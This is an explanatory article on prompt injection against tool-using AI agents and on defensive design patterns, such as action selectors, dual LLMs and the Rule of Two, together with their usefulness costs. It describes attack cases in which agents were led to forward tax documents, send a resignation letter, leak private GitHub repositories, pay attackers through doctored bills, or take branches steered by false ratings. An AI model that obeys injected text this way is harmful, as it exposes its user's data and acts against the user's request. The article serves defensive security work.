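# Restricting feedback from tool outputs in AI agents: design patterns against prompt injection and what they cost in usefulness

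## How a tool result can take over an agent

An AI agent is a language model that works on a request by calling tools, such as an email account, a browser or a database, usually in a loop. A tool result is whatever a call returns, such as a web page, a file, a row of data or an error message. Strangers write much of this material, and they can include text that the model treats as an instruction. This attack has been called prompt injection since 2022. One family of defences is designed on the assumption that the model may be fooled, and restricts what a tool result can do. These defences prevent the result from determining the agent's next action, or let it do so only through a narrow channel. This makes the agent less useful, because much of its usefulness comes from reacting to what its tools return.

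### The ordinary loop

The usual scheme goes back to *ReAct* (2022), by Yao, Zhao and colleagues. The model writes a thought (text that changes nothing outside the model), then an action (a tool call), receives an observation (the tool result), and starts again. Yao and colleagues write the agent's context at step t as the record of everything so far,

c_t = (o_1, a_1, …, o_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, o_t),

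with o for observations and a for actions, and the agent draws its next action from a distribution π(a_t | c_t). Nothing in that formula distinguishes one observation from another by who wrote it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, describe present agents in much the same way. The agent takes in the developer's system prompt and the user's prompt, may retrieve documents and reason about them, generates a tool call with its parameters, and adds the result to a single shared memory before the next round.

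The loop became popular because it kept models closer to the facts. Yao and colleagues had a model answer questions that require several Wikipedia passages, once by reasoning alone and once with lookups, and then reviewed 200 of the runs by hand. Invented facts or reasoning made up 56% of the failures without lookups and none of the failures with them, although the overall score was slightly lower with lookups (27.4 against 29.4). In 23% of the failures with lookups, searches returned nothing useful and the model then had trouble recovering. A poor tool result could therefore derail an agent even without an attack.

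Later work gives more practical reasons to keep the loop. Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, point out that a deprecated interface or a missing software dependency is enough to break a plan the agent cannot revise, and that nobody debugging a program knows in advance which files and logs will be involved. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, consider an agent that answers questions from a database. If the query results don't go back to the model, the agent can still write a query and plot the answer, but it cannot judge whether the rows are sufficient to answer the question.

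### One request, step by step

Suppose a user asks an email assistant to summarise their unread mail. At this point, the context holds the developer's instructions, a description of the tools and the user's request. The tools include search and forward because the assistant also handles those jobs.

1. The model generates a call that fetches the unread messages.
2. The mail server returns five of them, and the software around the model adds their full text to the context. Five outside senders have now contributed to the text from which the model will compute its next step.
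3. One message contains, among ordinary sentences, a sentence that asks for the user's tax documents to go to an outside address.
4. The model generates its next step from the whole context. The user wants a summary here. If the model instead produces a search for tax documents, the software runs the search, because the call is well formed and the tool is available.
5. The documents arrive as a further tool result, and the next call forwards them.

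The attacker needed only the user's email address, not a password or access to the user's machine. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) gives almost exactly this case as a hypothetical risk for Atlas, the company's browser with a built-in agent. It also demonstrates an attack email written by a model that OpenAI had trained to search for such attacks. The email sat in the inbox until the user asked the agent for an out-of-office reply. The agent found the email while working on that request and sent the user's chief executive a letter of resignation instead of writing the reply.

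Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails with hidden instructions designed to manipulate AI assistants as well as the human recipient. Such an email can do damage even if the assistant makes no tool call. If the user asks only for a summary, the attacker succeeds when that summary describes the fraudulent message as routine.

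### Why the model cannot keep the two apart

Prompt injection is similar to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field meant for, say, a surname, and the database runs them. Parameterised queries prevent this because the engine receives the surname as a value and can never interpret it as a command, whatever it contains. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, warns against expecting the same fix to work for prompt injection. A database engine handles commands and values in inherently different ways, whereas a language model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far, and both instructions and data are part of that text.

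Developers mark the parts of the context with separators and role labels, but Wang and colleagues note that the model still processes everything as one sequence, and that untrusted parts can imitate trusted ones. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) looked inside several models and found that they infer who is speaking from the style of the text, which outweighs the role label when the two conflict. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where role confusion was weakest to 70% where it was strongest.

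David C suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that someone without its privileges can trick into using them. He sees a good chance that prompt injection will never be fixable the way SQL injection was, and thinks designers should work on reducing its likelihood and consequences. Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the security project OWASP, gave the same diagnosis at a trade conference six months later, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026). He added that the stakes had risen because an injection that once produced a bad answer can now set off a chain of actions.

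### Control flow and data flow

Specifying what to restrict requires terms for the agent's behaviour. Xiang and colleagues write a single step as e = (a, I, O), where a is the action, I its input and O its output, and a plan as a sequence or graph of such steps. Control flow is which actions the agent takes, in what order and under what conditions. Data flow is how values, often the output of one step, reach the inputs and conditions of other steps. For the mail request, the user intends the control flow "fetch, then summarise", and the data flow carries the text of the messages into the summary.

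In the ordinary loop, only the user distinguishes control from data. The text of an email enters the context, and the context determines the next action, so any piece of data can become control. The attack that forwarded the tax documents changed the control flow by adding two actions the task didn't need. The attack that falsified the summary corrupted only data. Some cases are mixed. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an email assistant that is asked to reply to a message. Sending a reply is legitimate, but the message being answered influences what the reply contains or who receives it. A designer who fixes the choice and order of actions stops the first kind of attack but not the other two.

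Untrusted data is content that someone other than the user or the operator may have written. It can appear in a user's own calendar, which contains other people's invitations, or in a company's own database, which contains what customers typed into it. Some researchers also count hostile prompts from the user as prompt injection, and these are a real threat to a public chatbot. That threat doesn't apply to an assistant that acts with its user's own privileges, because the user gains nothing by attacking it. A consequential action is any tool call that can harm the user or the system, such as sending or forwarding a message, paying, deleting or publishing. Fetching unread mail does not count.

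### Three measures

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines the three quantities that researchers mostly use to measure attacks and defences. Its benchmark pairs 97 user tasks in simulated email, messaging, travel and banking environments with attacker goals, producing 629 security cases.

Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share it completes while an injection is present, and Debenedetti and colleagues count a case only if the agent also caused no harmful side effects. Attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. The benchmark checks outcomes with ordinary code that inspects the state of the simulated mailbox or bank account, rather than with a language model, because an injection that fools the agent might also fool a model acting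 as judge.

The last two do not add up to 100%. An agent that writes the summary but also forwards the tax documents fails on both counts. An agent that stops at the first odd sentence has an attack success rate of zero but has summarised nothing. An agent can also have a low attack success rate because it is incompetent. In the 2024 tests, more capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably because weak models failed at the attacker's task as well as the user's. An attack success rate is therefore of little use for assessing a defence without the matching benign utility.

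### The guiding principle

In June 2025, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues from ETH Zurich, IBM, Google and other institutions published six design patterns based on one principle. An agent must be designed so that untrusted input it has read cannot trigger a consequential action. At a minimum, after reading such input, the agent must be unable to call tools that could break the system's integrity or confidentiality. Its output must also be safe, because a link in a summary can send private data to whoever runs the linked site.

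Simon Willison, the developer who proposed one of the six patterns in 2023, puts this more bluntly in a blog post also titled *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025). He assumes that an attacker who gets any text into the prompt completely controls the model's output, including its tool calls. The designer then doesn't have to estimate how persuasive an email might be, only what the model could do at worst after reading it. For the mail request, the worst case is unacceptable as long as the forward tool is available while the five messages are in the model's context. Withdrawing the tool for this request would help, as would having a model with no tools write the summary.

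The principle uses a strong word, "impossible", but also a rather weak one, "trigger". Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge that several of the patterns stop an email from causing a message to be sent but let it influence the wording of a message the user asked for. If shaping a consequential action is as bad as triggering it, those patterns fall short of the principle.

The same group considers reliable safety guarantees unlikely for general-purpose agents as long as both the agents and their defences rely on the current class of language models. These agents have powerful tools, and users expect them to solve arbitrary tasks involving third-party data. Better models and better detection may make them safer, but only heuristically. Guarantees are more feasible for an application-specific agent, because its designer knows which few actions the job requires and can rule out the rest.

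The positive half of this claim rests on ten case studies, which argue from the structure of each design and do not measure attacks on it. The negative half is a judgement, which the group presents as one, and it has held up so far. OpenAI has strong commercial reasons to say otherwise, but it wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully "solved". The case studies also suggest how much usefulness a more general agent must give up to be safe. The software engineering agent is probably the most open-ended of the ten, and its safest design reduces outside documentation to a strictly formatted description of functions, so the agent loses all explanations and examples. Willison doubts that even this is strict enough, because a 30-character function name might still carry a message.

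Xiang and colleagues are less willing to give up on general-purpose agents. They want the agent to revise its plan when the environment requires it, and they accept that a language model must make some security decisions, provided the system strictly limits what that model can observe and decide. They expect this to strengthen security but do not guarantee it in every case.

### From no feedback to feedback under limits

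The available designs differ in how far a tool result can reach into the agent's control flow. From the strictest to the loosest:

- In the action-selector pattern, the model translates the request into actions from a predefined list and never receives their results.
- In plan-then-execute, the model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads any untrusted data, so that results can supply values but cannot add a call.
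- In the dual LLM pattern, the planner (the model that chooses actions) never sees untrusted data and leaves it to an isolated reader, a model without tools.
- Map-reduce is a special case of this, in which a separate isolated reader handles each document and returns something as small as a yes or no.
- In code-then-execute, the planner writes a complete program, and results can at most select among branches that the program already contains; CaMeL, as *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes it, does this in Python and passes untrusted data to an isolated reader.
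- Progent and DRIFT, two systems that Xiang and colleagues discuss, let tool results lead to new plans or permissions while the task is running, with a further model handling the change.

Context-minimisation, the sixth of the June 2025 patterns, does not fit on this scale because it deals mainly with the user's own prompt. The system removes that prompt from the context once it is no longer needed.

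Filters are meant to detect injected text before the model acts on it, and training is meant to make the model resist it. Both have to handle every phrasing an attacker can think of, and David C notes that there are infinitely many. OpenAI runs its automated attacker against its own agent and trains new versions on the attacks that succeed, which should make successful attacks harder to find. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* (October 2026) describes how a safeguard failed in the agent Manus. The safeguard flagged malicious emails, but researchers at Salt Labs disguised one well enough that Manus ran the code inside it before warning the user. The flaw has since been fixed.

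A restriction on actions would not have needed to recognise that email, but it can fail if the permitted actions are dangerous. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Fogel described attacks that an allow-list had made easier because it already included the commands the hijacked agent needed. Training still has a role in a restricted design. Xiang and colleagues argue that if the system passes a model only short, structured inputs and a narrow question, the model has to resist instructions only in that material, which is much easier than resisting them in any web page.

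## Finding which decisions depend on tool results

Restricting tool results makes an agent less useful only where the task needed them to decide something. A user who asks for a summary of unread mail has already chosen every action, and the agent needs the messages only for the wording of the summary. A designer can stop the messages from influencing any further tool call, and the user loses nothing. Other requests are impossible to complete unless a tool result decides something, so the designer has to find those decisions before choosing a pattern:

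1. List every tool the agent can call, including the ones it has for other jobs.
2. Mark each tool that can return untrusted data and each tool that performs a consequential action. Some tools get both marks.
3. Take a typical request and write down every decision it requires: which actions, with which values, and under which conditions.
4. For each decision, ask what it rests on. It may rest on the request alone, on a value in the data (the amount on a bill), on a choice among cases the designer can foresee (book the hotel only if its rating is above 4), or on actions that only the data names.

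### Marking the tools

You can't always tell from a tool's name that it is consequential. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* summarises guidance by Gee Rittenhouse of AWS, Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute and others, who want each tool call checked for what it touches and what happens if it goes wrong. By that test, a tool that only opens web pages is consequential if the model writes the address, because the address can carry private data. A payment can also carry text. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that rewrites its injections to get past a given defence, includes an attack on a simulated bank in which the payment was meant to carry a detail from the user's transaction history.

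The mark for untrusted data is easier to get wrong. Ma and colleagues treat everything a tool returns as untrusted, which is a safe default because the agent cannot tell from a text alone who wrote it. A designer who wants to exempt a source has to check who can write to it, which may have little to do with who owns it. *Conartist* (2026), a study of attacks on computer-using agents, includes attacks through mailboxes, shared folders, and databases to which outsiders can submit records through an authorised application without breaking in.

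*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) describes a demonstrated attack of this kind on an agent connected to the code-hosting site GitHub. The attacker's text, in an issue (a public problem report), described what looked like an ordinary fault that needed investigating. While investigating, the agent fetched information from private repositories and published it in the public one.

If an agent stores notes on what it has read, its memory needs the mark too. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), which compares agents with operating systems, points out that this memory may have no protected record of where its contents came from. Anyone who can write text that the agent later retrieves from memory can then change how the agent behaves.

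Error messages and file names are easily overlooked sources of untrusted data. An error message often repeats the input that caused it, and when an email bounces, the recipient's mail server may write the explanation. The sender of an attachment chooses its name, so a tool that lists a folder's contents can return untrusted data even if the agent never opens a file. These cases don't need a separate rule, because Willison's definition of exposure in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) includes any mechanism by which an attacker's text or images could reach the model.

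Marking individual fields instead of whole tools can be worthwhile. In a list of bank transactions, the bank generates the dates, while the other party may write the reference line. A stranger can still influence the amounts by sending a small payment, but cannot insert text into a numeric field.

### When restriction is needed at all

You can decide whether an agent needs restricting with either of two rules of thumb. Both use these marks and an additional mark for tools that access private data.

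Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read an attacker's text, collect the user's data and send it out. Removing any one of the three prevents this. The GitHub agent had all three through a single set of tools. Willison worries most about users who connect tools from several makers. Each maker can secure its own product, but none controls the combination, so a test for the trifecta has to cover the agent's whole tool list.

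The trifecta covers only data theft, as Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, acknowledges. An agent that deletes files because a web page told it to has leaked nothing. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) therefore includes changes of state. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, Meta wants an agent to have at most two of these properties in one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
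- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

If a request needs all three in one session, Meta says the agent shouldn't act autonomously and should need a person's approval or another reliable check. An email assistant could comply by reading only mail from trusted senders, which removes A, or by running in a test environment without real data, which removes B. It could also limit C by sending mail only to trusted recipients or only after a person has checked the draft. An agent can also change which two it has during a session. For example, it could browse the web first and then open internal systems, provided it loses the ability to communicate externally at that point.

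Ariel Fogel, the OWASP contributor, objects that attacks can work with only two of the properties present. According to Infosecurity Magazine, he said in June 2026 that research had already shown this, but the magazine doesn't identify the research. A phishing email could, for example, make an agent summarize it falsely even if the agent has no tool that sends or changes anything. Meta says its rule does not cover misinformation in the agent's answer.

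Willison raised a different pair, untrusted input and the power to change state, which Meta's diagram originally labelled "safe". Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B includes any sensitive system, so an agent without B can write only to places that don't affect its user's security, such as a tight sandbox. Meta changed the label to "lower risk".

Ayzenberg's reply answers Willison's case, but it makes the rule depend heavily on B. Somebody has to decide which systems matter, and that is much the same judgement as marking the consequential actions. B always holds for an assistant that handles its user's own mail or money, so the rule requires the designer to keep untrusted input away from consequential actions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the same principle.

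Fogel still calls both rules "helpful heuristics for reducing blast radius", which seems fair. They are quick to apply, and they show that some agents can keep the ordinary loop. One of Meta's examples is a research assistant that reads arbitrary websites, fills in forms and revises its plan as it goes. It runs in an isolated browser with no accounts logged in and little private information, so an attacker who hijacks it can waste the user's time or cause a wrong answer but can steal little.

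However, many of the agents people most want will fail the rules. A Sophos article in SC Media argues that practitioners want an agent to read their data, understand outside context and take action, which is the dangerous combination. The designer of such an agent then has to examine its decisions individually.

### Three classes of request

Ma and colleagues sort requests by how much the user leaves to outside content. A fully specified request names the action and all its values, such as changing the user's address to one written out in full. Questions also count as fully specified if they change nothing and the request determines the answer, such as how much the user spent in a given month. A parameter-open request names the action but leaves at least one value to outside content. Their example is a request to pay the bill in a named file, which contains the amount and the payee. An action-open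 request leaves the action to outside content, as when the user asks the agent to do everything on a to-do list at a web address.

The table applies the procedure to these three examples.

| | Change my address to the one given here | Pay the bill in this file | Do everything on my to-do list at this web address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted data the task requires | None | The text of the bill | The web page |
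| Consequential actions | Updating the account | One payment | Unknown until the agent reads the page |
| What decides the action? | The request | The request | The page |
| What decides the values? | The request | The bill | The page, and perhaps further sources it names |
| Foreseeable cases | None | Few, such as a bill already paid | None the designer can list in full |
| What false data can change if the agent follows only these dependencies | Nothing | Who receives the money, and how much | Any action the agent's tools allow |
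| Class | Fully specified | Parameter-open | Action-open |

An agent may have to read hostile text even when the user's request is fully specified. To add up a month's spending, for example, it has to read transaction records, and in the ordinary loop an injection in one of those records can lead to a payment. The task doesn't require the agent to choose actions based on the records, so the designer can prevent it from doing so without making it worse at the task.

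Even if the agent's action is fixed as paying the bill, the bill can still determine who gets paid. Ma and colleagues describe an attack in which a doctored bill gave a new account for the payment, as a genuine bill might, and the agent paid the attacker. The bill contained nothing that read as an explicit instruction to the agent, and a rule that allowed exactly one payment would not have stopped the attack.

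A task's class depends on how the user words the request as well as on where the data comes from. Two of the banking tasks use the same file of notices from a landlord. In one, which Ma and colleagues label parameter-open, the user asks the agent to read the file and adjust the rent payment accordingly. In the other, which they label action-open, the user asks it to follow the file's instructions precisely. The first request mentions the rent, which rules out most of what an attacker could add to the file.

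The procedure treats a condition on an action as a separate decision, but these classes do not. For example, a user might ask the agent to book a hotel if its rating is above 4, or to request a refund for a pair of shoes if their rating is below 4. Ma and colleagues label the hotel request parameter-open and the shoe request fully specified, though they acknowledge that not everyone would agree with all their labels. In both requests, whether the agent takes a consequential action depends on a rating, which strangers usually supply. An attacker can post false ratings to make the agent take the branch the attacker prefers, without adding any new action. A designer who relied on the label "fully specified" would overlook this attack, known as branch steering, so the condition needs its own entry in the list of decisions.

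Ma and colleagues labelled 117 tasks from the AgentDojo and AgentDyn benchmarks, classing 66 as parameter-open, 35 as fully specified and 16 as action-open. Researchers wrote the tasks, so these proportions are weak evidence about real requests. Ma and colleagues think typical requests are parameter-open or action-open, because users leave details to the agent.

### When the user asks the agent to obey the data

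If a designer lets web pages and files supply values but not determine actions, the agent can still pay the bill, and text in the bill cannot add a second action. Under the same rule, the agent cannot carry out any entry on the to-do list, including the user's own, because the user asked it to do what the page says. An attacker's entry on that page can have the same form as the genuine ones, so no rule against obeying data can block it and still let the agent do what the user asked.

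The AutoDojo tests fit this argument. Without a defence, attacks usually succeeded most often on action-open requests. Progent and DRIFT resisted these attacks much better, partly because they permitted only tools that read data on many of these requests. This blocked any payment the attacker wanted, but it also blocked any payment the list legitimately called for, unless the system later widened its permissions.

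The model could instead judge whether each entry looks like something this user would want, as a human assistant would. The protection then depends on the model's judgement again, and an attacker can write an entry that looks ordinary. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, has advised users of the Atlas browser against requests this broad. In a post that Willison quotes, Stuckey says asking the agent to add ingredients to a shopping cart is generally safer than asking it to review emails and take whatever actions are needed. Willison thinks it unfair to leave security decisions like this to users.

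The designer can sometimes avoid the problem by checking who can write to the page. If only the user can, the list is trusted data, and its entries are effectively part of the request. If other people can write to it, the agent can show the user the list and ask which entries to carry out. "Pay the electricity bill" is then a parameter-open request, and "tell Bob I'll be ten minutes late" is close to fully specified. But the user has to read the list, which is part of the work they wanted to hand over.

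## Choosing from a fixed list of actions

When a user spells out everything, as in "change my address to the one given here", the model has no need to read a tool result at all. The action-selector pattern takes advantage of this. The developer writes a list of actions in advance, and the agent handles each request in four steps:

1. The model receives the developer's instructions, the list of actions and the user's request.
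2. It returns the identifier of one action, along with any values the action needs.
3. Ordinary code checks that the identifier is on the list and that the values are allowed, and then runs the action.
4. The result goes to the user's screen and never back to the model.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues compare the model to a "switch" statement, the programming construct that picks one of several prepared branches. In the ordinary loop, the agent draws each action from π(a_t | c_t), where c_t contains every earlier observation. A selector draws its action from π(a | s, u), where s is the developer's instructions, including the list of actions, and u is the user's request. Its choice therefore doesn't depend on any observation. If a request needs several actions, the model has to name them all before the first one runs, or the developer has to combine them in code into one larger action.

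According to Willison, an agent that chooses from a fixed list of actions can send the user to a web page or display a message, but it can't read an email. If the user asks for a summary of unread mail, the agent can at best open the inbox. A file assistant built this way mostly loses the ability to search by meaning.

### Templates with typed slots

If actions couldn't take values, a shop's developer would need a separate action for every order. Most lists therefore contain templates, such as a prepared database query with placeholders that the model fills in. Each placeholder has a type, such as a date, a number within a range or one of five store names. The entry *action selector pattern* in an open-source catalogue of agent designs recommends checking all values against a strict schema before anything runs.

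A schema checks only the form of a value, so a well-formed order number that belongs to another customer would pass. One of the demonstration programs in *design patterns for securing llm agents code samples*, a public code repository, therefore accepts only valid order numbers that belong to the current user. Code has to check this against the logged-in account, because a user may be able to get the model to do anything.

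A request such as "return the sofa" contains no order number. The model can select "start a return", and the code can then show the customer's orders as buttons, which adds one click. This is safer than putting the order history into the prompt for the model to search, because that history is a tool result, and on a marketplace the sellers write the product names and could include malicious instructions in them.

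### Matching requests by similarity

Another version needs no language model to make the choice. The developer writes an allowlist of requests that an honest user might make, and software converts each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. It does the same with each incoming request and computes the cosine similarity to every entry,

cos(x, y) = x·y / (|x| |y|),

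which is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction. If the closest entry exceeds a threshold, the system accepts the request, and otherwise it refuses. A high threshold blocks honest requests with unusual wording, while a low one accepts more false matches.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues concede that an attacker can manipulate embeddings, but consider this acceptable because every request on the allowlist is presumably safe to execute. That argument works only if the system runs the action attached to the matching entry. If the system uses the match only to approve the request, then passes the original text to an agent, an attacker can add a malicious sentence to an ordinary request.

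Choosing by embedding similarity also seems to be less accurate than having an LLM choose. Rodrigues and Vas (2026), in *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, tested several methods on CLINC150, a benchmark with 150 kinds of request and some requests that fit none of them. Embedding similarity labelled 75.1% of the test requests correctly with the full training data, and 64.2% with five examples of each kind. Claude Haiku 4.5, which received only the list of labels, labelled 88.5% correctly. The embedding model was small, so a newer one might narrow the gap.

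### What the guarantee covers

Tool results never reach the model, so they cannot influence which action it selects or which values it fills in. This holds even if the model would follow an injected instruction. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call the pattern "immune to prompt injections", which is fair for injections in tool results but too strong in general.

An injection can still arrive in the user's own prompt, either because the user is hostile or has pasted text from a hostile website. It can then trigger any action on the list, with any values that pass the checks. The designer can at least work out the worst case by considering what would happen if an attacker chose each action.

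The model can also select the wrong action for an honest request, with no attacker involved.

Tool results can also harm the user who reads them. If a courier's delivery note contains a link to a fraudulent payment page, the selector displays it like any other note. Loading an image in a result can reveal to the image's author that the user has opened the result, but it can't leak private data unless something builds the image's address from that data. Displaying results as plain text, without images or live links, removes some of this risk, but convincing false text can still deceive the user.

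The code behind an action can also let untrusted data influence what the agent does. The pattern catalogue advises developers to build multi-step work in code, which keeps the model out of it. But if that code issues a refund whenever the courier's record lists a parcel as lost, anyone who can write to the record can trigger refunds. This is branch steering, even though no model has been fooled. The guarantee extends to everything the agent does only if the code doesn't make consequential actions depend on untrusted data.

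### How a conversation undoes it

Chat software usually keeps a single history and sends all of it to the model on every turn. If that history includes tool results, the guarantee lasts only one turn. For example, a customer asks where a parcel is, and the code displays the courier's note. When the customer replies "OK, thanks", the model also reads the note, and a sentence in it can make the model select "cancel order". The attacker still can't trigger anything outside the list, but can now influence which action the model selects.

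The remedy is to keep two histories. The user sees the full conversation, while the model receives only the user's messages, the identifiers of the actions it selected and a status code for each. The codes must come from a fixed set, because an error message can contain text written by a third party.

This makes the agent worse at following a conversation. "Cancel the second one" refers to an order on the screen that the model has never read. The developer can handle this case by giving the action a position parameter, from 1 to 5, and having the code store which order was in each position. The agent still can't handle "Cancel the one that's late" unless the code can look up late orders.

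The alternative is to withdraw actions. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) studies when this works, with software checking every step of the proof. It compares an agent with a reference version that follows the same plan but never obeys untrusted text, and counts as a leak only what the reference version would not have disclosed. Injections add no leaks if the system permanently revokes every tool they could call, no later than the agent's first read of untrusted text. The theorem assumes, among other things, that each injection is a single call. It covers agents whose plan is fixed in advance, not those whose model chooses every call, so it applies to a selector in conversation only by analogy.

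These proofs depend heavily on timing. One of Dongol's example agents gives up its sending tool after reading an email but before reading a secret, and it can still leak whatever was already in its memory. By analogy, a chatbot would have to withdraw "cancel order" before the courier's note enters the model's history, and keep it withdrawn for the rest of the conversation. A customer who checks on a delivery would then need a new chat to cancel the order, so keeping two histories seems better for most shops.

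### A customer service chatbot

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss a furniture retailer's chatbot that answers questions about opening hours, products and returns, and can also file a return, schedule an installation or cancel an order. Its knowledge base belongs to the company and contains no product reviews, so they consider injection through the data unlikely. They worry more about the customer's prompt. A customer may paste in a malicious prompt that sends their own data to an attacker, or coax the chatbot into saying something embarrassing and publish a screenshot.

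A simple defence is a classifier that decides whether a prompt is about furniture. It makes one decision for the whole prompt, so an attacker can get past it by combining a question about sofas with an unrelated request. A selector, which can only choose from a fixed list of actions, avoids this problem because no action matches the unrelated request. It also never shows users the model's own words, so an attacker has little embarrassing output to screenshot.

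A list for this shop might begin like this (the entries are illustrative):

| Action | What the model may fill in | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| Show opening hours | A store from a fixed list | Displays the hours |
| Show price and dimensions | A product name as the customer typed it | Searches the catalogue and displays matches |
| Open payment settings | Nothing | Opens the panel, where the customer makes the change |
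| Start a return | Nothing | Shows the customer's orders as buttons |
| Cancel an order | One of the customer's own open orders | Displays the order and asks for confirmation |
| None of these | Nothing | Asks the customer to rephrase, or offers a person |

Opening a panel is better than changing the payment details directly, because a wrong selection then wastes only a few seconds of the customer's time. When a consequential action is unavoidable, the confirmation should state the exact action and values. In Dongol's example, a user approves the next use of a sending tool, and an injected call uses up that approval to send private data. If the approval covers only the exact reply, the injected call can't use it to send anything else.

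The list needs a "none of these" option, or the model will fit every request to the nearest action. Models are fairly good at using it. In the CLINC150 test, Claude Haiku 4.5 recognised 85.6% of the requests that fitted no label, compared with 58.1% for RoBERTa, a smaller model that Rodrigues and Vas had trained on the benchmark's own examples. *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (2025) describes a way to combine the two kinds of model. A fast classifier handles the requests it is confident about and passes the others to a language model, which either picks one of the classifier's top candidates or rejects the request. The language model's training data includes requests whose correct label is missing from the candidates, so that it learns to reject them.

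When to bring in a person is largely a business decision. It seems sensible to bring one in when a second attempt at rephrasing fails, when the customer disputes what an action did, or when the customer asks. The shop should also do so for decisions that call for discretion, such as a refund after the deadline, even if customers request them often. The employee then reads whatever the customer wrote. If the employee uses an AI assistant to summarise the conversation, the customer's text is untrusted data for that assistant.

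### How many requests a list can serve

No selector-style system published in 2025 or 2026 appears to include a measurement of what share of real requests its list of actions covers. The public code samples are only demonstrations. A calculation with made-up numbers can still show which quantities matter.

Suppose the list covers 85% of requests and the model selects the correct action for 96% of those. The agent then serves 0.85 × 0.96 = 81.6% of all requests, takes a wrong action in 0.85 × 0.04 = 3.4% and cannot serve the remaining 15%. This assumes that the model recognises every request the list does not cover and never rejects one that it does.

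The benchmark gives an idea of the errors that assumption leaves out. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the right label for 89.2% of the requests that had one. It wrongly rejected about 3.5% of them and mislabelled about 7.3%, as calculated from the other scores that Rodrigues and Vas report. It also gave a label to 14.4% of the requests that should have had none. The last column of the table applies these rates to the same invented shop, and the middle column shows an invented longer list.

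| | Invented list | Invented longer list | First list with benchmark error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests the list covers | 85% | 92% | 85% |
| Correct selection among those | 96% | 92% | 89.2% |
| Served | 81.6% | 84.6% | 75.8% |
| Wrong action | 3.4% | 7.4% | 8.4% |
| Not served | 15% | 8% | 15.8% |

The benchmark column is probably too pessimistic for a furniture shop, because CLINC150 has 150 labels across ten domains, the model had no examples to learn from, and stronger models now exist. About a quarter of the benchmark's wrong actions (2.2 of the 8.4 points) come from requests that nothing on the list covers, and the rest come from requests that the model matched to the wrong item.

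A longer list covers more requests, but each new entry usually adds less than the one before because the developer will have started with the most common requests. In the middle column, the longer list serves 3 percentage points more requests but more than doubles the wrong actions. To keep wrong actions at 3.4% while covering 92% of requests, the model would have to select correctly 96.3% of the time, slightly more often than it did with the shorter list.

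Whether selection gets worse depends on which actions the developer adds. In *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, Li (2026) tested libraries of 5 to 200 skills, which are packaged instructions that a model selects by description. Accuracy held up to a certain size and then fell sharply, and similar descriptions caused much of the drop. A model is therefore more likely to confuse "cancel order" with "cancel installation" than with "show opening hours". Having the model choose a category before choosing an action helped.

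The CLINC150 results suggest a milder effect. When Rodrigues and Vas split the labels into two lists of 75, the model got about 94% right on each, compared with 89.2% on the full list. But the shorter lists apparently had no option to reject a request, and wrongly rejected requests account for most of the difference.

A longer list of actions may especially weaken a model's ability to recognize when none of them fits a request. *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025) argues that language models find it harder to spot requests that match no label when there are more labels, and reports accuracy gains of 8% to 12% on two models from shortening the list. If so, lengthening the list leaves fewer requests uncovered, but the model detects a smaller share of those that remain.

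The developer can keep a long list and show the model only part of it. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) tested a learned policy that sets how many of 370 tools to present for each request. The policy showed 7 tools on average, and the right tool was among them 90.3% of the time, almost as often as when the system always showed 50 (90.8%). In a separate check, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the right tool 93.1% of the time when the list length varied by request and 87.1% of the time when the list always had five tools. Filtering the list adds a new kind of failure, since the model cannot select an action that the filter has left out.

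In these percentages, opening the wrong settings page counts the same as cancelling the wrong order. A shop would do better to count wrong actions separately for each entry in the list, and to be cautious about adding consequential actions, because each addition also increases what an injection in the user's prompt can do.

### Removing the user's prompt

A selector shows people raw results, but they often want an answer in sentences. Letting a model write one brings back the risk that the result or the user's prompt can influence what it writes. Context minimisation addresses the risk from the prompt. The model first translates the request into something like a database query, and the system then deletes the original prompt from the context before a model writes the answer. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a customer who asks for a quote on a car and tries to talk the chatbot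 into a large discount. The system removes the customer's message, including the attempt at persuasion, before the model writes the quote.

Willison found the explanation slightly confusing, but he takes the protection to depend on the returned data being unable to contain any text from the original prompt. That seems right, so the designer has to check what text the query includes. If a search term contains the customer's words and the database echoes it back, the returned data will include any injection in those words.

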